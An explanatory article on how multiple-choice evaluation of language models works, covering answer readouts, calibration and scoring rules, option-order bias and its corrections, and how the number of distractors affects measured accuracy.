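# How the Framing of Answer Options Shifts Measured AI Uncertainty and Accuracy

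## How a list of options becomes a score and a confidence

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Multiple-choice exams are one of the most common ways to test one. The tester shows the model a question and a list of possible answers, records which answer it picks, and checks that against a key. This produces a score, which is the share of questions the model got right, and, if the tester wants it, a measure of the model's confidence. Both numbers depend on the list as well as on the model. Reordering the answers, or adding one that no informed person would choose, can change either number even though the question is the same.

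*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which option best describes a renewable energy source, with the choices coal (A), oil (B), solar (C) and natural gas (D). These four choices are the option set, K is the number of choices, and the letters are arbitrary labels. Solar is the gold answer, the option marked correct in the answer key. The other three are distractors, wrong options that a good test-writer makes plausible enough to catch someone with a misunderstanding.

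*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a school reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. Scoring machines later made the format cheap to use at scale, and easy grading also attracted language-model researchers. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, 71% of the tasks were multiple choice. The strongest models now score close to the maximum on many of these tests. For that reason, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a hard four-option science test, from its main index in September 2026. The format is still used in multilingual testing and in research on small or half-trained models. It is also used in a new class of product, the decision model, which returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text.

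### Taking an answer out of the model

A readout is a method of getting an answer or a probability from a model. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. For the letter readout, the prompt contains the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:", and the tester looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Suppose the model gives C 0.48, D 0.16, and A and B 0.08 each. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens that could begin a reply, such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives a distribution over the options: solar 0.60, natural gas 0.20, coal 0.10, oil 0.10.

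A tester can also leave the letters out and score the words. In this option-text readout, which researchers often call cloze scoring, the prompt holds only the question, and the tester computes how probable "Solar" or "Natural Gas" is as its continuation. For an option with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ after a question $x$, the score is the log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

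Every extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so testers usually divide by length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a correction that subtracts the log-probability an option has without the question, so that an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. Under cloze scoring, the prompt doesn't include the alternatives. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the tester scores their full text.

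In most tests of leading models, the model now writes its answer freely, often after a stretch of reasoning, and a program searches the reply for the chosen letter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prompt that asks for a last line in the form "Answer: A". The program searches for that form first and tries looser patterns if it finds no match. It uses the last match, so that a model can correct itself. A single written answer gives a choice but no probability, though testers may have no alternative with closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a 2026 mathematics test, uses likelihoods for open models and written answers for closed ones, whose token probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

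A tester can get a confidence from written text by asking the model to state one. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, requests a confidence between 0% and 100% next to the answer. The model produces this number in the same way as the rest of its reply, and it may not match the letter probabilities.

Decision models have a readout built in. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe the interface: the caller sends a text, a question and a set of options, each with a short label and usually a definition, and receives a probability for every option. In the model that Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, built, the network computes a number $z_k$ for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

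$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The sum includes only the offered options, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is wrong.

### One model, two answers

These readouts can give very different results. Lee and colleagues ran 22 open models on eight benchmarks with both the letter readout and the option-text readout. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with option text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with option text. The MMLU gap is unsurprising because questions like the energy one ask "Which option best describes…", but the option-text readout doesn't show the model the options, so "Coal" may be as natural a next word as "Solar". Lee and colleagues suggest that option text does better on HellaSwag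 because its items look like the ordinary text on which models train.

Even with the same prompt, the option letter with the highest first-token probability may differ from the answer the model writes. For the older chat model Llama2-7b-Chat, *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a mismatch on 51.4% of MMLU questions, with an accuracy of 41.0% for the written answers and 34.9% for the first token. One cause is that a reply can begin with a word that matches an option letter but has nothing to do with the choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C".

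The choice of readout can also change an experiment's conclusion. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed a model of 1.7 billion parameters to 4-bit precision and tested it on 2,000 items where it had to choose the correct answer over a made-up one. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the option text, normalised for length, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they scored the option letters. Qian and colleagues found that two setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, though the setups differed in several choices besides the readout.

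Confidence also depends on how it is measured. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their answer-letter probabilities on the same questions. Token probabilities also change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer constant and changed only the text before it. The mean probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer.

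### Accuracy, chance, log-odds and entropy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice is the gold answer. Someone who guesses blindly among K options scores 1/K on average, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. Chance-corrected accuracy removes this free credit:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

A guesser now scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.60 on a four-option test and 0.67 on a ten-option test.

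The correction accounts only for blind guessing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) includes a check in which six chatbots answered one day's news questions twice, once with five options and once with none. They got 86.9% right with the options and about 70 to 71% without. Blind guessing on the questions they could not answer would have raised the lower score to about 77%. The other ten points must come from something else, perhaps recognising an answer on sight, ruling out weak distractors, or stricter grading of free text.

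Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers its choice. Solar counts as one right answer whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.30, as long as it is still the most probable option. The log-odds between two options do measure the strength of the preference. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, in units called nats. For solar against natural gas, they are ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10. Log-odds of zero mean that the two options are equally probable. Log-odds are also useful when the list changes, because rescaling doesn't affect them. If natural gas is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, solar rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and coal from 0.10 to 0.125, but the log-odds between them stay at ln 6, or 1.79. If the log-odds do change, the model's probabilities have shifted in some way beyond rescaling.

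Entropy describes the uncertainty of the whole distribution in one number:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally likely. The energy distribution has an entropy of 1.09 nats, against a maximum of 1.39 for four options. The maximum for ten options is 2.30, so a longer list allows higher entropy even without a change in the model's behavior.

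### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give this standard definition in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They checked developers' reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

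The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|.$$

For example, a model might give five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and get four right, and give five more with a confidence of 0.6 and get two right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group has half the weight, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

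A model can have an ECE of zero without knowing any of the answers, if it gives every option 25% on every four-option question and is right a quarter of the time. ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins and which probability the tester uses as the confidence. In the energy example, that could be the raw 0.48 on the letter C or the rescaled 0.60. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, one was 0.891 and the other 0.066.

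### The log score and the Brier score

Proper scoring rules close that loophole by grading the probabilities themselves. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper, such as scoring a forecast by the probability it gives the gold answer, with higher scores being better. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the energy distribution expects a score of 0.42 from reporting it honestly and 0.60 from claiming to be certain of solar.

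Two proper rules dominate in practice. With $p_c$ for the probability of the correct option, and $e_k$ equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the others, they are

$$\text{log score} = -\ln p_c, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - e_k)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Four imaginary forecasts for the energy question show how they behave:

| Solar | Natural gas | Coal | Oil | Log score | Brier score |
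|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.92 |

The log score depends only on the probability of the correct option, a property that Greenberg calls locality, so the top two rows have the same log score. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, and it is worse when one distractor gets all of it. A confident error scores at most 2 under the Brier score but has no upper limit under the log score. Some papers use a two-outcome version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence in the chosen answer and 1 if that answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. This version gives 0.16 instead of 0.22 for the top row, and figures from the two versions are not comparable.

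### A change in the model or a change in the score

Experimenters alter an option set in several ways, none of which changes the facts about energy. They reorder the options, so that solar moves from C to A. They add a new distractor such as charcoal, or a second copy of coal. They replace an option, for instance solar with "none of the above", which then becomes the gold answer. They also merge options, such as coal, oil and natural gas into "a fossil fuel", or split one, such as solar into panels and heating.

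A result can change after such an edit for two reasons. The model may have changed its probabilities in response to the new prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), for example, documents models that pick a different answer when the same options appear in another order. Or the probabilities may be the same, but the scoring rule treats them differently. Merging the three fossil fuels by adding their probabilities from the original forecast raises the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.32 but leaves the log score at 0.51.

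Karmakar and Chatterjee show especially clearly that a score can depend on how a program extracts answers from the replies. They asked five models to reason before answering school science questions, then graded the replies with a program that read only the first character. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% under other prompts. When a second program searched the same replies for the final answer, average accuracy was 76%.

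Published comparisons often change the instructions and the scoring rule at the same time. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests 31 models under marking schemes from education, such as asking which options are wrong or letting a model try again until it is right. Several schemes changed the models' ranking more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. But each scheme changed both the instructions and the scoring, so the ranking alone cannot show how much of the shift came from each.

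Under cloze scoring, an added option never enters the prompt, so it cannot change the log-odds between the existing options, and any fall in solar's share comes only from rescaling. A letter readout or a decision model like GLiDE processes the whole list, so a fifth option can both take a share of the probability and change the log-odds between solar and coal. Comparing those log-odds before and after the addition isolates the second effect.

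## Reordering the options

Accuracy, the log score and the Brier score do not depend on the order of the options. If the option "solar" moves from C to A and the score changes, the model's output must have changed, either because of the new order or because its answers vary from run to run. Most other edits to the options also change what the rule scores, so order effects are the easiest to trace to the model.

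### The first measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT questions with three to five options from five tests. For each question, they used the answer key to look for the order of options that most helped the model and the order that most hurt it. GPT-4 normally scored 57% on abstract algebra, but it scored 80% with the helpful orders and 27% with the harmful ones. On a logic test where it normally scored 92%, the gap was 13 points. No single reshuffled exam would produce such scores, because the order is chosen separately for each question, but the gap shows how many answers depended on order. The researchers conjectured that the model is unsure between its top two or three options, and that a preference for certain positions then sways its choice.

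*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In the simplest experiment, the researchers moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on the original MMLU, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% with correct answers at D to 74.2% with them at C. Llama-30B trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points on the original test but beat it when every correct answer was at A.

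A model that favors option A may prefer the letter A or the first position, so Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests to separate these effects. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, only reduced the bias to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. Most of the bias in this model therefore came from a letter prior, a preference for certain letters whatever text they label. Some other models, including Llama-30B, still showed a clear position effect without the letters.

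*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the order of the choices, or to the method of selecting an answer, moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) shuffled MMLU's answer choices twice and gave ten open models credit only for questions they got right in both the original and a shuffled version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon-40B-Instruct's from 54.7% to 39.8%.

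Those drops overstate the harm to accuracy. A score that requires two right answers can't exceed the ordinary one, and random guessing would drop from 25% to about 6%. Gupta and colleagues also point out that more than 95% of MMLU questions originally listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling removes that order, which may make some questions harder to read.

### Flip rate times positional skew

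These studies measured how often an answer changes with the order of the options and which letters the answers favor. Ok and colleagues worked out how the two measures are related and tested both in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options. With four options, the orders are ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, so each option appears once at each letter. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

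A question flips if the content of the model's chosen option changes in any of these orders. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A every time, which was correct in the original order, where A was heat, and wrong in the other three. In those three, heat still had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

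A question that doesn't flip behaves differently. Its chosen option visits every letter once, so its answers are spread evenly over the letters. Only flipping questions can make the overall letter counts uneven. Let $f(r)$ be the share of all answers that land on letter r, $g(r)$ the same share among flipping questions only, and FL the flip rate. Then

$$f(r) = (1-\text{FL})\,\frac{1}{K} + \text{FL}\; g(r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = \text{FL}\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

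Each letter's departure from an even share is FL times its departure among the flipping questions. Standard deviations scale in the same way:

$$\text{SD}(f) = \text{FL} \times \text{SD}(g).$$

Ok and colleagues call the left side the pooled standard deviation and $\text{SD}(g)$ the positional skew. Neither factor needs an answer key. Suppose two imaginary models each answer ten four-option questions in all four rotations, which makes 40 answers per model:

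| | Flipping questions | Their answers on A, B, C, D | All answers on A, B, C, D | Flip rate | Positional skew | Pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 of 10 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
| Model Y | 8 of 10 | 14, 6, 6, 6 | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.087 |

Models X and Y have identical overall letter counts and pooled figures, but Model X gives order-dependent answers to two questions and Model Y to eight. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a physical-commonsense test and Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test had nearly the same pooled value from opposite combinations of the two factors.

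The identity is exact only if every option appears equally often at every letter. With four orders drawn at random, its two sides typically differed by about a sixth. Testing only the four rotations also misses some flips. For the models that Ok and colleagues tested on all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for rotations alone.

### Which questions flip

More accurate models flip less often. Across all pairings of a model with a benchmark, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was -0.95. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions of the two measures. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K orders, so a model with accuracy A cannot have a flip rate above K(1 − A). With four options, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of questions. At 75% accuracy or below, the limit is at least 100% and so has no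 effect, but the correlation among four-option results in that range was still -0.88.

Within a single benchmark, a model's answer is more likely to flip when its two leading options are close in probability. If one flipping and one stable question are drawn at random, the flipping question has the smaller probability gap 85% of the time in the typical pairing of model and benchmark. The figure is still 76% among questions that the model gets wrong in every order, so the gap doesn't only reflect accuracy. This correlation fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty but doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

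The positional skew has a different source. When an answer flips, it tends to move to a letter that the model's letter prior favors, and models with a more uneven prior have a larger skew. The two factors need different fixes.

### Dividing out the letter prior

In their correction, PriDe, Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability observed on a letter is proportional to the product of the model's prior for that letter and its belief in the option the letter labels. Suppose a model's beliefs are solar 0.6, natural gas 0.2, coal 0.1 and oil 0.1, and its letter prior is 0.64 for A and 0.12 for each of B, C and D. With coal at A and solar at C, solar gets 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 and coal gets 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, so solar narrowly wins. With natural gas at A, gas gets 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 and beats solar's 0.072. Dividing each product by its letter's prior recovers the beliefs, so solar wins in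 both orders.

To find the prior, PriDe takes a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and asks each in every rotation. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \ln P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter } i) = \ln P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) + \text{constant}.$$

Across the reorderings, every letter labels every option once, so the model's beliefs about the options add the same total to each letter and become part of the constant. This leaves only the model's prior for each letter. PriDe averages the priors from the sampled questions and divides the average out of the model's probabilities on all the other questions, which then need only one order each.

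Ok and colleagues found that PriDe barely changed the flip rate, since 3.5% of questions stopped flipping but 2.7% started. PriDe would end all flipping if every question had exactly the same letter prior and the model's beliefs never changed with the order. However, it corrects each order separately with an average prior, and nothing in the method makes the answers in two orders agree.

### Averaging over orders

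The alternative is to ask a question in several orders and combine the probabilities each answer receives, whatever its letter. For the radiator question, heat's probabilities in the three rotated orders add up to 1.20, while no distractor can total much more than 0.68, because each was option A only once. Heat also had the highest probability in the original order, so adding that order makes heat the clear choice.

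Ok and colleagues tested a low-compute correction that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a steady preference for early letters over late ones cancels out, but a preference for A and D over B and C remains. They compared the methods on benchmarks with at least three options. The first two columns below give the typical change from the uncorrected answers. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the letters assigned to the gold answer. A rank reversal is a pair of models whose accuracy ranking depends on the rotation.

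| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Range (points) | Rank reversals | Accuracy (points) | Wrong in every order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | 32% lower | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order times reverse | 42% lower | 24% lower | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order times reverse | 42% lower | 37% lower | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

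PriDe and the reversal method do about equally well on the range, but comparisons between two models are more stable after the reversal method because fewer individual answers depend on the order of the options.

As the last column shows, averaging also removes some correct answers that depended on the order of the options. Suppose the correct answer is solar, and a model picks it only in the one order out of four that lists it as option A, choosing natural gas in the other three. Before averaging, the model is right a quarter of the time on this question. Averaging will probably settle on natural gas, which makes the model wrong in every order. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option in this way. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

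Averaging over all K rotations also leaves some order dependence, because a rotation keeps the same neighbors side by side. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested this on two small Qwen3 models by comparing the answer averaged over the four rotations of the original order with the answer averaged over the four rotations of the reversed order. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two answers differed on 19% of questions, down from 42% when comparing single orders. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they differed on 15%, down from 28%. Accuracy rose by 5.3 and 3.8 points, respectively.

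### Runoff, a rule for decision models

Order matters more in a decision model, because software often acts on its answer directly. The order may be incidental, set by the layout of a web page, for example. TypeSafe AI, which sells the decision model Jev, warns in its documentation that models tend to favor the first option listed. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that reordering the options changed 6 to 20% of Jev's labels on three classification tasks and 62 to 77% of those from Laya, an open decision model, though with only 30 examples per task. Errors can also build up when one decision leads to the next, and *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) finds that order sensitivity grows over the steps of a multi-step task.

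Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, propose a rule called Runoff that makes the caller's order irrelevant. It has two stages:

1. The model judges each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, and the odds of "yes" against "no" give each option a provisional probability. Runoff keeps the smallest group of leading options that holds at least 99% of the total and contains at least three options.
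2. Runoff ranks this group by provisional probability and shows it to the model in every rotation of that ranking. It averages the log-probabilities and divides the group's total probability accordingly. Options outside the group keep their provisional probabilities.

Neither stage uses the order in which the caller lists the options, so the model receives identical requests from two callers who list the same options in different orders. The second stage is necessary because judging options one at a time was less accurate, averaging 63.3% over two open models and five benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for the full rule.

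Huang and colleagues compared Runoff with cyclic averaging, which averages over all K rotations of the full list. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after one shuffle, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Cyclic averaging | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
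| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Laya | 30.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 |

Jev and Mercury Decide show small remainders because they can return different probabilities for identical requests. Runoff's accuracy stayed within two points of cyclic averaging's on every model in the table. It did worse on questions that need reasoning, where the first stage more often discarded the right answer. With 20 options, it was about four times faster on Qwen3-8B because it compared roughly four candidates instead of 20.

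On Qwen3-8B with 20 options, the flip rate was 7% when the one-at-a-time judgments were nearly certain and above a third when their top probability was below 80%. Yet the top probability from the ordinary list readout, which is the one most users see, stayed between 93% and 99.5% throughout, so it was almost no help in identifying which answers depended on the order.

Huang and colleagues also shuffled only part of the list. Rearranging the three leading options among themselves changed 14.0% of answers. Rearranging only the other 17 changed 15.3%, although the model had assigned those options almost no probability. A bias toward particular letters cannot explain the second result, because the leading options kept their letters.

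### Questions with no meaning

Both knowledge and bias affect a model's score on ordinary tests. To remove the effect of knowledge, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, created NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. They gave each question four random-word options and marked one as correct at random, so a model without access to the key should score about 25%.

One study gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question and moved the correct answer to the same letter in the examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. The reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, referred directly to the letters of the example answers. Qwen3-8B also scored well above chance, but its reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

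Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, which a second program matched to the closest option. Several models fell close to 25%, but others stayed near 50%. On real benchmarks, the same format cut the variance across orders to about a third and slightly reduced accuracy.

A high score on NonsenseQA shows that a model can use the pattern in the examples, but not how much the pattern influences a model that knows the answer, because the pattern is the only clue to a NonsenseQA answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a large effect on MMLU in a small model. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15 points with the letter of the correct answer when the prompt had no examples, and by 57 points when it had five.

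### Stronger models

Li and colleagues ran the same test on larger models. With no examples and a direct answer, accuracy varied across the four answer letters by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its variation to 1.5 points. Results in other languages were less reassuring. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese with the step-by-step prompt, compared with 3.6 in English. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias.

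A model can be about equally accurate whichever letter marks the correct answer and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered, as long as those changes don't favor any one letter. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) describes such a case. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, the spread of its accuracy across letters fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate, or how often reordering changed its answer, hardly moved, from 54.7% to 53.3%. Reasoning can also make answers less stable. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped two answer options in questions about social stereotypes. An open model with 9 billion parameters changed its choice on 40 to 67% of the questions with thinking on, and on 18 to 27% with thinking off.

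High accuracy also makes position bias hard to detect. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls. A standard statistical test could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, there are too few wrong answers to reveal a pattern. Frontier models score above it on standard MMLU, so Tamba interprets a missing signal there as "not measurable, not unbiased". The limit on flips from Ok and colleagues supports this interpretation, since at 97% accuracy at most 12% of four-option questions can flip across the rotations, however strong the letter prior is.

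Closed models can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes order effects harder to measure. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle both images and text, therefore subtracts the answer changes that occur when the order stays the same. Ok and colleagues ran a similar check on three OpenAI models, using 535 MMLU questions and one-letter replies. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers changed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear order effect, at 16.8% and 21.0%. Without the same-order repeats, most of Luna's answer changes would have been wrongly attributed to reordering.

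The result is clearer on harder questions. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as a decision model, it answered repeated requests identically, so any changes in its answers after a shuffle came from the order alone. Shuffling the options changed 27.7% of its answers on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 62%. It changed 22.3% of answers for Mercury Decide, which scored 64%, and 7.7% for Jev, which scored 82%. All three accuracies fall inside the range where Tamba could detect the bias.

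## From four options to ten, a hundred and more

Adding wrong options to a question lowers the score of any model that sometimes guesses, because a blind guess is less likely to be right. A longer list may also change the model's behavior. It can lead a model to pick a new distractor on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, and a model may compare a hundred candidates less thoroughly than four. Measuring the effect of the number of options requires keeping the questions the same, but the best-known move from four options to ten also changed the questions.

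### MMLU-Pro

By 2024, the strongest models all scored 86 to 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four models got right. They then added problems from a science website and two collections of university-level problems, many of which need long calculations. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options to give each question ten options.

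Some of those distractors turned out to be correct answers. A second model flagged suspicious options and human experts removed the bad ones, almost 2,000 of them from the MMLU questions alone. Afterward, 83% of the questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 16 to 33% lower than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72.6%, down from 87.4% on MMLU, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from one point to nine. But as Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) point out in *Rigel-Ladon*, the questions and the number of options both changed, so either or both could have caused the drop. The new questions probably account for a good part of it. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19% on MMLU-Pro, while most models did better on MMLU without it.

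Ten options did not keep the test hard for long. Claude Fable 5.1 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) on September 1, 2026, with 92.4%. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

### The same questions with fewer distractors

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separated the two causes by randomly deleting distractors from ten-option MMLU-Pro questions. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and a program rewards each answer that matches the key. They trained two small open models on 8,004 questions and tested them on 1,413 others, varying the number of options in both training and testing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

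| Model | Options in training | 2 options | 4 options | 6 options | 8 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 50.1 |

After training with ten options, Llama scored 11 points lower on the ten-option test than on the four-option test, and Qwen scored 14 points lower. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains only about half of this drop. If Llama could answer some questions correctly without guessing and picked at random on the rest, its 69.8% on four options would mean that it could answer about 60% without guessing. It would then score about 64% on ten options, but it scored 58.6%.

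The table also shows that Llama did better on two-option questions after training with two options, and on ten-option questions after training with ten. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the number of choices. When the researchers had each model write eight extra distractors for its own two-option training questions, accuracy on the ten-option test rose by about four points for both models.

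The number of options should hardly affect a model that works out its answer before looking for it among them. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested this in late 2024 with 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 300 deduction puzzles from the bAbI dataset. They gave each problem either 5 or 11 options, the last always being "Something else", and graded the written reasoning by hand, separately from the final choice. The table shows how many points less accurate each model was with 11 options than with 5 when the right answer was not "Something else". A minus sign means a gain.

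| Model | GSM8K, choice | GSM8K, reasoning | bAbI, choice | bAbI, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | -4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.7 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | -1.3 | 6.0 | -1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.7 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

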